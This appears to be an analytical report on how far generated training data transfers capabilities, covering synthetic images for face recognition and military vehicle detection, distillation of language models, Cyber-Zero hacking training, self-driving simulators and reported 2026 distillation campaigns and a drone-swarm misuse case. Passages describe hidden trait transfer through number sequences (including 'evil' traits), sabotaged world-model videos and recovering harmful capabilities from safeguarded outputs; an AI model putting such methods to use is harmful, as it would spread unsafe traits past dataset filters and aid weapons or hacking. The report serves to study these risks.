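A network trained on enough generated pictures can do better than one trained on the original photographs. Karthikeyan, Unger and Eilertsen (2026), in *Representation-Conditioned Diffusion Models for Guided Training Data Generation*, trained generators on about 130,000 ImageNet photographs in 100 categories. A classifier trained on the photographs scored 77.3%. One trained on the same number of generated pictures scored 69.4%, and one trained on four times as many scored 79.3%. This is less surprising given that ordinary augmentation of the real photographs reached 81.6%, and that the generator relied on descriptions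 of each photograph from an image model trained on other data. Classifiers trained on pictures from a generator that used only category names never scored above 68.5%. The best result, 82.2%, came from adding twice as many generated pictures to the real photographs.

Generated pictures can help more when real ones are scarce. In *Beyond Objects* (2025), a network trained on 5 or 10 photographs of each type of aircraft, car or bird became 6% to 35% more accurate when 100 generated pictures per type were added. But scarcity isn't enough if the generator can't produce realistic pictures of the subject. When Wang and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 3 to generate microscope images of particular blood cells, the images looked very different from real ones. *Limitations of Synthetic Data Generation in Specialized Data-Scarce Domains* (2026) found only limited gains for trauma and weld images. The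 generated examples were easier to sort into categories than real ones, so the classifier probably learned little from them about difficult cases.

### Recognizing real people after training on generated faces

Face recognition has well-established public benchmarks, and it can be used in surveillance to search camera footage for a particular person. Boutros, Struc and colleagues (2023), in *Synthetic Data for Face Recognition*, explain that developers became interested in generated faces because of legal and ethical concerns about using real people's biometric data. Generated faces could also spare the builder of a surveillance system the work of collecting photographs.

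Generated faces now work well as training data. *Vec2Face+ for Face Dataset Generation* (2025) introduced the first generated training set to give higher accuracy than CASIA-WebFace, a widely used set of real faces, on five standard tests. That version had millions of pictures. A smaller one reached 99.35% on LFW, the best-known test, in which the system decides whether two photographs show the same person. Even the larger version was about 7 points behind CASIA-WebFace on another test, Hadrian, and about 3 points behind on a third, Eclipse. *Beyond Real Faces* (2025), a review, likewise finds that generated sets beat some real ones but can't compete with the largest.

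Accuracy on pairs of photographs is a poor guide to performance in surveillance, where a system compares each face with many others. *A Comparative Study on Synthetic Facial Data Generation Techniques for Face Recognition* (2025) therefore also tests whether a network can pick the right person out of a gallery. For some of the pair tests, it measures how many true matches a system finds when it wrongly accepts only one in 10,000 pairs of strangers. Even at that error rate, a camera that compares every passerby with a watch list of 10,000 people would produce on average one false match per passerby.

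Researchers still usually test these systems on photographs of real people. *Benchmarking Face Recognition without Real Faces* (2026) examined whether generated faces could replace those photographs, using 24 recognition models. Rankings of the models on the best two of twelve generated sets agreed with rankings on real benchmarks about as closely as the real benchmarks agreed with one another. These rankings are useful for choosing between models, but they don't give the error rate to expect in real use.

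Researchers built Vec2Face+ specifically to make face datasets, so its success is only indirect evidence of how well a network would learn from faces made by a general-purpose image generator.

### Military vehicles with few real photographs

In *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain* (2026), Fokkinga, van Woerden and colleagues at the Dutch research organization TNO tested generated pictures as training data for a military task. They trained a detector to find and identify 15 types of vehicle, including tanks, howitzers and trucks. The detector had either 8 or 24 real photographs of each type to learn from, and they tested it on 449 other real photographs.

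The score is mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100. A detector scores well if it finds the vehicles, identifies their type correctly and makes few false detections. The comparison also included images rendered by a conventional simulator from 3D models of the vehicles.

| Training pictures | 8 real photographs per type | 24 real photographs per type |
|---|---|---|
| Real only | 62.9 | 83.1 |
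| Generated only | 48.8 | 57.7 |
| Real and generated | 70.9 | 85.9 |
| Real and simulator | 77.8 | 87.9 |
| Real, generated and simulator | 79.1 | 88.4 |

Generated pictures added 8.0 points when the detector had 8 photographs per type and 2.8 points when it had 24. Without generated pictures, going from 8 to 24 photographs per type raised the score by 20.2 points, so adding generated pictures to the 8 photographs gave about 40% of that gain. Simulator renderings added more than generated pictures did, 14.9 points with 8 photographs and 4.8 with 24. Once the detector had those renderings, generated pictures added only 1.3 and 0.5 points, not much larger than the variation between repeated runs.

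On these numbers, the generator helps only people who have no 3D models of the vehicles. Fokkinga and colleagues see its main advantage as not needing such models, which take work to build. They also tested a second kind of generated picture that drew on the simulator's 3D models. Adding these pictures to the real photographs and renderings raised the scores by 4.9 and 1.4 points, to 82.7 and 89.3, so a generator can also help people who already have a simulator.

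The detector relied on more real data than the labels "8" and "24" indicate. It had already learned from large general collections of pictures, and the researchers used another 10 real photographs of each vehicle type to choose the best version of it during training, which is more than the 8 it trained on in the smaller setting. Even the "generated only" scores depend on real photographs, because the generator had learned what each vehicle looks like from the same 8 or 24. The researchers repeated each experiment three times, but with the same photographs, and a different eight might give a somewhat different gain.

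Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026), in *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection*, review research on detectors that must work in conditions missing from their training data. Several studies they cite found that variety in synthetic pictures matters more than realism. The vehicle results partly fit this. The simulator's pictures were less realistic than the generated ones but covered more viewpoints, and they helped more when combined with real photographs. But training on the simulator's pictures alone gave a score of only 26.6, well below the score for the generated pictures. The comparison isn't a fair test of realism, because the generator, unlike the simulator, had learned from real photographs of the vehicles.

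The review also finds that a small amount of real data often helps a great deal. In the vehicle study, adding 8 photographs per type to the simulator renderings raised the score from 26.6 to 77.8. Hofmeijer and colleagues consider the reason an open question, but the real data may stop the detector from relying on quirks of the synthetic pictures. They doubt that the remaining gap between synthetic and real data can ever close completely, because nobody can anticipate every condition in which a detector will be used. Four of the review's five authors also worked on the vehicle study, so the two papers are not independent.

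### From a still picture to a working system

Every photograph in the vehicle test shows a vehicle, usually close up, but most frames from a camera in the field would contain none. If the system checks ten frames a second and makes a false detection in one frame out of 1,000, it will raise 36 false alarms an hour. The test score doesn't measure this rate. Fokkinga and colleagues also note that close-up vehicles are easy to locate, so most of the improvement probably came from naming the vehicle type correctly. They suggest testing smaller and more distant objects in cluttered scenes, which they expect to be closer to military use.

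Besides detecting objects, a working system may have to follow them from one frame to the next, run on a small computer, and pass its results to a person or machine that acts on them. A detector that scores well on photographs can still be too slow for video, or lose an object whenever something passes in front of it.

A network's score on one set of pictures can greatly overstate how well it does the same task on another. Peng and colleagues trained a network on generated pictures to recognize a detached retina, and it scored 0.963 on a public set of real eye photographs but only 0.663 on a private set of patients. A specialized eye model trained on real photographs fell slightly further, from 0.937 to 0.628, so generated training data can't fully explain the drop.

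The medical scores also measure only whether a network ranks patients correctly. Halving every probability would not change the ranking or the score, but a doctor who relied on the halved probabilities might send sick patients home. Peng and colleagues checked the accuracy of the probabilities separately. For pneumonia and kidney stones, the networks trained on generated pictures gave more accurate probabilities than those trained on real ones, but on other tasks they generally overestimated the risk.

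## Experiments with small language models trained on a larger model's text

Researchers can usually run the same tests on a language model and a student model trained on its text, then calculate how much of the gap in scores the training closed. For the first wave of ChatGPT imitations, the training often closed none of the gap.

### Copying ChatGPT in 2023

By the spring of 2023, several groups had fine-tuned small open models on ChatGPT's answers and reported results close to ChatGPT's own. Vicuna's developers, for example, claimed 90% of ChatGPT's quality. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested such claims by training models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of ChatGPT's output, much of it from conversations that users had posted online. About 70 crowd workers compared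 these models' answers with ChatGPT's, without knowing which was which, and judged roughly 70% of the imitations' answers to be as good or better.

Results on standard tests were very different. On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, ChatGPT scored 31, while the 13-billion-parameter model scored 20 before it trained on the conversations and 15 afterwards. Adding more conversations didn't raise scores for factual knowledge, coding or general academic subjects, but starting from a larger model did.

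The student models had mainly learned how ChatGPT writes. When ChatGPT answered a question with a list, the original model also gave a list 13% of the time. The imitation model did so 81% of the time, about as often as ChatGPT did on a second try. Asked about machine learning, the best imitation model produced the same sort of overview and list as ChatGPT, but the content was completely wrong. A crowd worker who doesn't know the subject could easily miss the errors.

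The paper's title overstates its results. Gudibande and colleagues also had ChatGPT write 6,000 short questions and answers resembling those in Natural Questions, and the 13-billion-parameter model scored 27 after training on them. It recovered (27 − 20)/(31 − 20), or 64%, of the gap, compared with −45% for the broad conversations. The researchers concluded that copying ChatGPT on one task is far more feasible than copying it on everything. Someone who wants a system for a single harmful purpose may only need to copy the ability to do that one task.

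It isn't clear how much of that 64% is knowledge. The test counts only answers that match the reference exactly, so a student can score higher by learning to reply in two or three words, or lower by learning to reply in paragraphs, without any change in the facts it knows. Gudibande and colleagues suspected that the conversational style of the training data clashed with the tests.

### Reasoning traces and checked answers

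The 2023 student models learned from ordinary chatbot answers, whether or not those answers were correct. Developers have since trained student models on reasoning traces, in which the teacher model writes out its working before it answers, and have used automatic checks to select the good traces.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is a prominent example. The teacher, R1, learned partly by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. A program compared its final number with the correct one, or ran its code on test cases. Outside checks like these can add information to generated data. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), an intermediate version of R1 then wrote candidate solutions, and DeepSeek kept the best and mixed them with other material to make about 800,000 training examples. DeepSeek also fine-tuned six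 smaller open models on 800,000 samples from R1.

To test whether a smaller model could have learned the same things without the teacher, DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family directly by reinforcement learning, for more than 10,000 steps, on mathematics, programming and science problems. The table compares it with the Qwen model of the same size that trained only on R1's text. The last column gives the share of the gap recovered, here measured from the reinforcement-learning model's score up to R1's.

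| Test | Reinforcement learning only | R1's text only | R1 itself | Share of gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 47.0% | 72.6% | 79.8% | 78% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics problems) | 91.6% | 94.3% | 97.3% | 47% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 55.0% | 62.1% | 71.5% | 43% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2% | 57.2% | 65.9% | 66% |

The model trained on R1's text did better on every test. The AIME set has only 30 problems, but the difference there is about eight problems, and the programming result also favors that model.

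The comparison leaves out the cost of training R1, a model with 671 billion parameters. That cost doesn't matter to someone who can already get R1's output, which is much of the attraction of distillation. DeepSeek also didn't use reinforcement learning on the six student models after training them on R1's text, though it expected reinforcement learning to improve them substantially. The scores are therefore probably a low estimate of what someone could achieve by starting from the same text.

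Training on R1's text made the smallest student, with 1.5 billion parameters, good at competition mathematics but not a good general model. It scored 28.9% on AIME 2024, while OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o, which doesn't write out long reasoning, scored 9.3%. On the graduate-level science questions, where guessing gives 25%, the student scored only 33.8% and GPT-4o scored 49.9%. In programming, GPT-4o scored about twice as high on LiveCodeBench, but the student had the higher rating on problems from the contest site Codeforces.

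This doesn't quite settle the 2023 dispute, because several things had changed at once. The students started from better base models, the training sets were far larger, the text contained reasoning, and the tests measured problem-solving more than recall. Gudibande and colleagues had argued that better base models would help more than additional imitation data, and DeepSeek's results don't contradict that. The difference between problem-solving and recall may matter too. Tang and Yang found that a teacher's skill passed to a student much more readily than its memorized facts, although they used a different training method.

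### Which teacher, which student, how much text

A more capable teacher model doesn't reliably produce a more capable student model. Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, had 11 teachers solve the same 5,000 mathematics problems and trained five students on each teacher's solutions, making 55 pairs. They repeated the procedure three times. The table gives average scores on four mathematics tests for some of these pairs.

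| Teacher | Teacher's own score | Qwen 2.5 (7B) student | Qwen 3 (4B) student | Llama 3.1 (8B) student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (671B) | 91.1 | 47.3 | 55.8 | 28.1 |
| GPT-OSS (120B) | 88.3 | 40.7 | 47.9 | 15.2 |
| Qwen 3 Thinking (4B) | 87.3 | 51.8 | 61.9 | 28.2 |
| Magistral Small (24B) | 71.0 | 47.6 | 52.2 | 22.8 |

DeepSeek-R1 scored 20 points higher than Magistral Small, yet the Qwen 2.5 students trained on their solutions finished within half a point of each other. A teacher with 4 billion parameters was as good as R1 for the Llama student and clearly better for the two Qwen students. The choice of student mattered more than the choice of teacher. The Llama student never scored above 28.2 with any of the 11 teachers, while the Qwen 3 student, half its size, never scored below 40.2. A generator's own test score is evidently a poor guide, by itself, to what it could teach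 another system.

Yang and colleagues found a better predictor, which requires the student and a sample of the teacher's text. For each token in the text, they recorded the student's surprisal, −log p, where p is the probability the student gave that token. They also recorded the token's rank, which is 1 if it was the student's first choice, 2 if it was the second, and so on. Their measure is

(average rank) / (average surprisal),

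and lower values are better. A token that the student ranks first with 90% probability has a ratio of 1/0.105, or about 9.5, and there is little to learn from it. A token ranked second with 10% probability has a ratio of 2/2.3, or about 0.9. One ranked 500th with a probability of 0.01% has a ratio of about 54. The measure therefore favors text that the student wouldn't usually have written but that was among its leading options. Its correlation with the students' final results averaged 0.86 in strength. One possible reason R1 is a mediocre teacher for some small models is that too much of its text is out of their reach.

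The kind of teacher can matter even when the teachers are the same size. *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026) used two teachers with 8 billion parameters each, a reasoning model and an ordinary one, to label about 400 articles, then trained students with fewer than a billion parameters on the labels. The reasoning model's labels raised the quality of the students' summaries by 18.7 points, while the ordinary model's labels raised it by 0.6, which was not statistically significant. However, neither teacher was best at every part of the task.

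Training on more text usually helps, up to a point. In *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation* (2026), a Llama model with 8 billion parameters scored 71.8% after training on 16,500 examples and 79.7% after training on 88,900, but the last two increases in data added only 0.3 and 0.4 points. A model specialized in mathematics scored 77.9% with the smaller set and gained only 2.7 points from the larger one.

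A much bigger increase in data can still make a large difference. Yang and colleagues' Llama student averaged 28.1 on four tests after training on R1's solutions to 5,000 problems. DeepSeek's own Llama student of the same size, trained on 800,000 samples, scored 50.4% and 89.1% on two of those tests, so it would average 34.9 even if it scored zero on the other two. The training and testing weren't identical, but the gap is hard to explain without the extra data.

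More text may not help very small students. *AgentArk* (2026) found that a student with 0.6 billion parameters did not improve steadily with more data and sometimes got worse. In *Scaling Laws for Task-Specific LLM Distillation* (2026), a student half the size of its teacher recovered only part of the teacher's performance, however many examples it trained on. Extra examples raised its accuracy most consistently when they included the teacher's reasoning. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that when the student's size and the amount of text are fixed, a better teacher helps at first, but further improvement in the teacher can make the student worse. That result comes from the first, general stage of training, so it may not apply to fine-tuning on solutions.

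### Traits that pass through unrelated text

In all these experiments the training text was about the thing the student learned to do. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning, in which the text seems unrelated to what the student learns. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes and repeats the experiment. The researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats, then ask it to continue sequences of random three-digit numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything except numbers and fine-tune a student on the rest. In some cases, when they ask the student for its favorite animal, it says "cat" far more often than before.

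Much of this research relies on a condition that *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026) calls a shared initialization, meaning that the teacher and the student start from the same weights. A little algebra suggests why this could matter. Suppose both models start from the same weights and extra training then changes the teacher's by a small amount Δ. On any set of prompts, including number sequences, the teacher's outputs will differ from the student's by about JΔ, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. One training step that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is a small positive number. The overlap between this step and the teacher's own change is

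Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0.

The student's weights therefore move partly in the same direction as the teacher's did, or they don't move at all. That direction includes whatever made the teacher prefer cats, although the student isn't guaranteed to pick up that part. Δ would have no special meaning for a student with unrelated weights. The argument covers only a single small training step, while real training takes many.

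Nief and colleagues found the effect fragile. They mostly used LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights W₀ alone and learns a correction to them:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA.

The rank r limits how complicated the correction BA can be, and α controls its size. The transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when the researchers fine-tuned all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the instruction that comes before a conversation. One Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training and in 50.4% after training on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher. With a blank system prompt instead of the one used in training, the trained model mentioned wolves in 12.9% of its answers. Llama 3.1 showed no effect.

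Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*, found that the teacher's favorite animal stood out from every alternative in 2 of 16 cases with 1,000 examples, and in 14 of 16 with 40,000. They also tested more consequential traits. Training students on number sequences from a teacher instructed to be evil raised the share of their answers that people judged unsafe from 3.3% to 38.0%.

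In one experiment, Dong and colleagues trained student models only on number sequences written by a teacher model that had been trained on school mathematics problems. The students' scores on two mathematics tests rose as the number of sequences grew, while scores in control experiments stayed much flatter. Dong and colleagues think the sequences passed on a general tendency to work through problems.

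They also found some transfer between model families, so the teacher and student don't strictly need a shared starting point. They told a Qwen teacher that it was GPT, then trained a student from Google's open Gemma family on 100,000 number sequences the teacher had generated. The student ranked "GPT" first among possible names for itself. Animal and plant preferences transferred between families more weakly and noisily. In *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, Draganov and colleagues passed biases between families using a dataset of concise answers, and none of their defenses reliably detected those biases in the data.

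Dong and colleagues also trained their students with LoRA, so their results don't rule out that the effect is a product of that method. Worked solutions would still be better than random numbers for training a model in mathematics. The finding matters more to someone who hopes to make a dataset safe by removing every example on a dangerous subject, because it gives a reason to doubt that this always works. But there is still little evidence that real abilities pass through unrelated text.

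### Security exercises and persuasion

Some researchers have trained small models on generated text about subjects with obvious potential for misuse. In *Cyber-Zero*, Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned open models on 9,464 simulated attempts at hacking competition exercises, in which contestants search deliberately vulnerable software for a hidden piece of text. They then tested the models on 323 exercises from competitions they had kept out of the training data. The table shows how many exercises the largest Qwen 3 model, with 32 billion parameters, solved in a single attempt at each.

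| Level of exercise | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| High school (91 exercises) | 60 | 75 |
| University (192) | 9 | 26 |
| Professional (40) | 2 | 7 |
| All (323) | 71 (22.0%) | 108 (33.4%) |

Smaller versions improved by 9 to 10 percentage points. The amount of training data also mattered here. A model with 14 billion parameters scored 60.4% at the high-school level without training on the exercises, 58.2% after training on a tenth of them, and 73.6% after training on all of them.

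The language model DeepSeek-V3 wrote all of the simulated attempts. But it worked from 6,188 write-ups by human contestants explaining how they had solved the exercises, so much of the expertise came from people. Zhuo and colleagues compare their trained models mainly with the same models before training. To isolate DeepSeek-V3's contribution, they would have had to train copies of those models directly on the write-ups.

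They describe their best model as comparable to DeepSeek-V3 and to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which solved 37.2% of the exercises. This is good evidence of capability transfer but weak evidence of uplift, because anyone can download DeepSeek-V3 and use it directly. The main gain is that the smaller model is cheaper to run. Because the smaller model performs about as well as DeepSeek-V3, an evaluator who had given DeepSeek-V3 the same exercises would have had a fair idea of what its student could do.

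Zhuo and colleagues also tested two models that other developers had specialized for software engineering. The larger one solved 12.7% of the exercises, compared with 23.2% for a general Qwen model of the same size and generation. The smaller one solved none and often failed to follow the instructions. Training in software engineering had apparently made these models worse at hacking, even though both involve reading and writing code.

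The share of training data that comes from a generator is harder to determine for persuasion. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), by Hackenburg and colleagues, studied AI models in political conversations, using data collected with help from the survey company Prolific. A model writes only part of its conversation with a person. If researchers select conversations for training by how far people changed their minds, the selection also adds information from people. An increase in persuasiveness after such training would count as capability transfer only to the extent that the model's messages caused it. A fair test would compare those messages with persuasive text written by people and selected in the same way.

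### Claims about dangerous abilities

Kaunismaa and colleagues reported in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs* (January 2026) that training an open-weight model on a safeguarded model's permitted outputs recovered about 40% of the capability gap in one hazardous field.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, makes a broader claim in its September 2026 report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*. Referring to its own research on distillation, the company states that a model distilled from a frontier model can help achieve dangerous capabilities, including in biology and hacking, "even when the harvested exchanges contain little about those subjects." Its explanation is that general reasoning ability affects performance on nearly every task, so a student model that acquires a teacher's reasoning can improve in fields that the training text barely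 covers.

If this is right, removing dangerous subjects from a model's answers would not be enough to stop others from distilling dangerous abilities from it. But the report gives no figures or method and doesn't name a study, so a reader can't tell which student models Anthropic trained, how large the gains were, or whether the student models could do anything that a free model couldn't already do. Anthropic has a commercial interest in discouraging others from distilling its models, but it can also test them without their safeguards, which few outsiders can do.

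The published experiments give mixed evidence. DeepSeek's results show that reasoning ability passes to students and is useful for many kinds of problem, although its training examples covered several fields. The software-engineering models in Cyber-Zero show that strong training in one field can fail to carry over to another. Neither experiment tests Anthropic's claim directly, which would require training a student on text with almost nothing about the dangerous subject and comparing it with the same student before training.

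Anthropic also states that Claude's safeguards against misuse do not transfer to distilled models. Its earlier post, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, said only that such models were unlikely to retain these safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026) presents no experiments to support its claim that distilled models keep strong coding abilities but learn little, if any, of the source model's safety training.

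In 2023, by contrast, Gudibande and colleagues found that their imitations of ChatGPT became less toxic as they trained on more of its conversations, and learned to decline some requests in much the same way. The two positions are compatible if student models learn refusals only when the training text contains them. Ordinary ChatGPT conversations include many refusals, while a collection of programming solutions probably includes almost none. Training on a model's text cannot copy the filters that a company runs on its own servers.

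## What is known of use outside the laboratory

Some companies train commercial systems on generated data, but they seldom publish a comparison that would show how much it helps. A laboratory can measure this by training one robot policy with generated clips and another without, then testing both under the same conditions, while a company usually describes its method and reports how well the whole product works. Armed forces tend to reveal even less, and much of what the public knows about misuse comes from the developers of the models involved.

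### Self-driving cars

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, relies heavily on simulation. In February 2026, it announced a new simulator, the Waymo World Model, built on Genie 3, a general-purpose world model from Google DeepMind (Waymo, 2026). Genie 3 was trained on a very large and varied set of videos, and Waymo trained it further to generate camera images with matching readings from lidar, a laser sensor that measures distance. Engineers can change the weather with a written instruction, rearrange the road and its traffic, or turn an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation of what a Waymo car would have sensed.

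Waymo's simulator can show situations that the company's cars have rarely or never recorded, such as a tornado, a flooded street or an elephant on the road. According to Waymo, most simulation models in the industry learn only from driving data that their developers collect, which limits them to what the developers' cars have encountered. Waymo's simulator uses Genie 3, which can also draw on the other videos it was trained on. A generator's ability to draw on such wider data is the main theoretical reason to expect capability transfer, and Waymo is using it in a commercial product.

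Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes how the driving system is trained in a simulator by reinforcement learning, while another model, the Critic, evaluates its driving. The Critic also searches recordings from real roads for poor driving. Waymo then generates better responses to those situations, trains the system on them and tests the new version in simulation before releasing it. Bloomberg's *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout* (2026) reports that Waymo also intends to use scenes made with Genie 3 for training on rare cases.

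None of these accounts gives a figure for how much the generated scenes improved driving on real roads. Waymo's published safety figures cover the complete system. In Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026), Waymo states that in 127 million miles its cars had about a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers. That record also reflects the cars' sensors, detailed maps, years of real driving, and a separate program that checks each planned movement. Waymo had already reported a more than ten-fold reduction in December 2025, two months before it announced the new simulator, so Genie 3 probably contributed little to the reduction.

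Even Waymo would find it difficult to measure the gain, because the scenes show events that almost never happen. Suppose a certain emergency occurs once every 10 million miles. Waymo's cars would have met it about 20 times in the 200 million miles they have driven. If better training raised the share they handled well from 80% to 90%, they would have had 18 successes instead of 16, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

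Waabi, another developer of self-driving vehicles, told Axios that its simulator had a "realism score" of 99.7%, based on the company's own method of comparing how a vehicle drives in simulation and in reality. The score measures how similar the two are, not how well the vehicle drives or whether generated scenes improved its driving. A high average can also hide large errors in rare situations, which are the main reason for using such a simulator.

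A third company, Wayve, uses a world model to generate rare events, such as emergency braking and sudden cut-ins, for training and testing, according to *National Security and Policy Implications of World Models* (Tran, 2026), a primer from the US think tank the Institute for Security and Technology. Wayve's model is narrower than Genie 3, so its use is weaker evidence about what a general-purpose generator can pass on.

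Two safety researchers told Axios that the industry relies too much on generated data. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, objected to using simulated data both to build world models and to validate them. Philip Koopman asked where the "ground truth" would come from when one AI system trains another. The concern applies to Waymo in particular, because its driving system, simulator and Critic all derive from the same underlying model. If that model wrongly predicts that cyclists will stop at a certain kind of junction, the driving system could learn the error and still pass its simulated tests and score well with the Critic.

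Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes tens of billions of simulated miles but concludes that there is "no substitute" for driving without a human in the car, partly because simulations can smooth over unfamiliar situations. This conclusion also favors Waymo, since few competitors have nearly as many driverless miles, but it is consistent with the robot experiments, in which generated data usually worked best alongside real data.

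### Military interest

In 2023, Deng judged that the use of synthetic data in international security had "mostly remained experimental and exploratory." Armed forces already had a reason to want it, because simulated images come labeled. In a US survey that Deng cites, only 32% of civilian defense staff and 13% of active-duty personnel thought their agency had the systems it needed to label data effectively.

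The public evidence from 2026 still consists largely of experiments and forecasts. The Dutch study of military vehicles tested detectors on photographs, not in the field. Tran describes how world models could aid weapons programs, drones and attacks on industrial machinery, but presents nearly all of these uses as possibilities. One example is a drone that builds a picture of its surroundings from its own sensors so it can navigate when an enemy jams satellite signals.

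In most of Tran's examples, someone runs the world model itself, either inside the drone or while planning an operation. These uses could matter a great deal, and testing the world model's own predictions might reveal them, but they wouldn't transfer capabilities through training data.

Tran also argues that a general world model could help less capable states develop advanced weapons with fewer physical tests. This depends on whether the model's training data contains the relevant physics. Ordinary videos may show how buildings collapse or vehicles move, but they contain little about machines whose test results are secret. Tran makes a similar point about industry, arguing that more computing power can't replace the specialized data China's factories produce.

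Militaries also have reasons to be wary of generated training data. One study that Tran cites found almost no correlation between how realistic generated videos look and how well they follow the laws of physics. In another, researchers tampered with a driving world model to make it produce subtly wrong videos. Training on these videos made object detection about 4% worse and planning about 20% worse. The videos still looked normal, so a person checking them might not notice the sabotage.

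Tran reports that a 2025 Chinese research roadmap for robotics prioritized world models and that China's military is prioritizing autonomy. This shows interest in the technology but doesn't establish that any weapon has been trained on its output. But armed forces have reasons to keep their training data secret, so published reports may lag well behind actual use.

### A drone project that used real footage

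Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse describes six operations connected with conventional weapons. In one, a small group in Russia, probably freelancers, set out to build a swarm of explosive drones that could select and attack targets, including people, without a human decision. The group used Claude to write and test much of the software. They ran the software in simulation and loaded some of it onto real circuit boards, but Anthropic does not describe any flights.

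The group also trained an image classifier to distinguish enemy from friendly targets, using pictures from real combat footage of the war in Ukraine that it had scraped. This is evidence that the group didn't need generated data to build a classifier. It had a plainly harmful purpose, a very capable language model, a rented computer for training, and a ready supply of real pictures.

That conclusion is an inference, because Anthropic doesn't discuss generated data in this case, and the group may have used some in addition to the footage. Anthropic also gives no accuracy figure for the classifier, so it isn't clear that real footage alone was enough to make it work well.

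The war in Ukraine has produced an unusual amount of video, but someone who wanted to recognize a rare vehicle might have only a few photographs of it. Generated pictures could be more useful in that case, as they were in the Dutch vehicle study.

The drones' design included a second trained system, a small language model that would decide when to attack, observe or return. Anthropic doesn't state in its published account what text this model was trained on. If a larger model wrote that text, the project would be an example of capability transfer in a weapon.

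Claude's known contribution was software engineering, which evaluators can test without training another system. Anthropic developed new tests of drone engineering alongside the report.

Theft is also an alternative to training on generated data. Anthropic describes a suspected Russian espionage group that stole the development software for a drone's vision system and spent several days working out how the system worked. A group able to do that might gain little from training a vision system on generated pictures.

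### The distillation campaigns of 2026

The clearest reports of training on a general-purpose model's output against its developer's wishes concern language models. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of collecting Claude's answers to improve their own models. It counted over 13 million exchanges with Claude by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 150,000 by DeepSeek. Anthropic's September report gives counts for five companies. The daily averages below come from those counts and assume that "May to July" means all 92 days.

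| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day | Main targets, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | 1.6 million | Reasoning, software engineering, long tasks |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | 250,000 | Reasoning |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | 860,000 | Reasoning |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 200,000 | Reasoning, hacking exercises |
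| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | 20,000 | Coding |

The totals cover very different periods, so ranking the companies by them is misleading. DeepSeek's total is about half of Moonshot's, but its daily rate was more than three times as high. Anthropic also accuses SenseTime and MiniMax in the September report, but gives no counts for them.

Alibaba's traffic seems to have grown quickly. *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026) gives an earlier count of 28.8 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5, or about 640,000 a day. That period overlaps with the later one, so the two counts can't be added. If Anthropic used the same method both times, the average after June 5 was at least 2.2 million a day. But the later count may include exchanges from before June 5 that Anthropic had not linked to Alibaba when it made the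 first count.

According to Anthropic, Alibaba used the collected text to help train versions 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 of its Qwen models. The 151 million exchanges are almost 190 times the 800,000 samples DeepSeek used to train its smaller models in 2025, but they can't all be counted as training examples. Zhipu used most of its exchanges over one ten-day period to clean up text it had already collected. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers, and Xiaomi used Claude both to judge answers and to rebuild the software environments from earlier coding sessions. A generator can therefore help train a model by checking data and building practice environments, as well as by writing examples.

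Anthropic alleges that Moonshot passed almost 300,000 requests from users of its Kimi models to Claude over ten days, showed those users Claude's answers, and kept at least some of the exchanges for training. It makes a similar accusation against DeepSeek. 林 (2026), in the Taiwanese news report *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑*, points out that a distilled model can answer without its teacher, while a service that forwards questions still depends on the other company's model. If the allegation is true, someone who tested Kimi through Moonshot's online service might partly have been measuring Claude. Testing a downloaded copy of the model would avoid this.

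Anthropic describes one company in the table, Zhipu (known outside China as Z.ai), as seeking hacking ability. Before releasing its model GLM 5.3, Zhipu turned public records of software flaws into competition-style exercises and had another US company's leading model solve them. It used Claude mainly to grade the answers. This resembles the Cyber-Zero experiment, but Anthropic gives no comparable before-and-after figures for GLM 5.3. Security researchers also use hacking skills to find and fix flaws, so the campaign doesn't by itself show that Zhipu intended to attack anyone.

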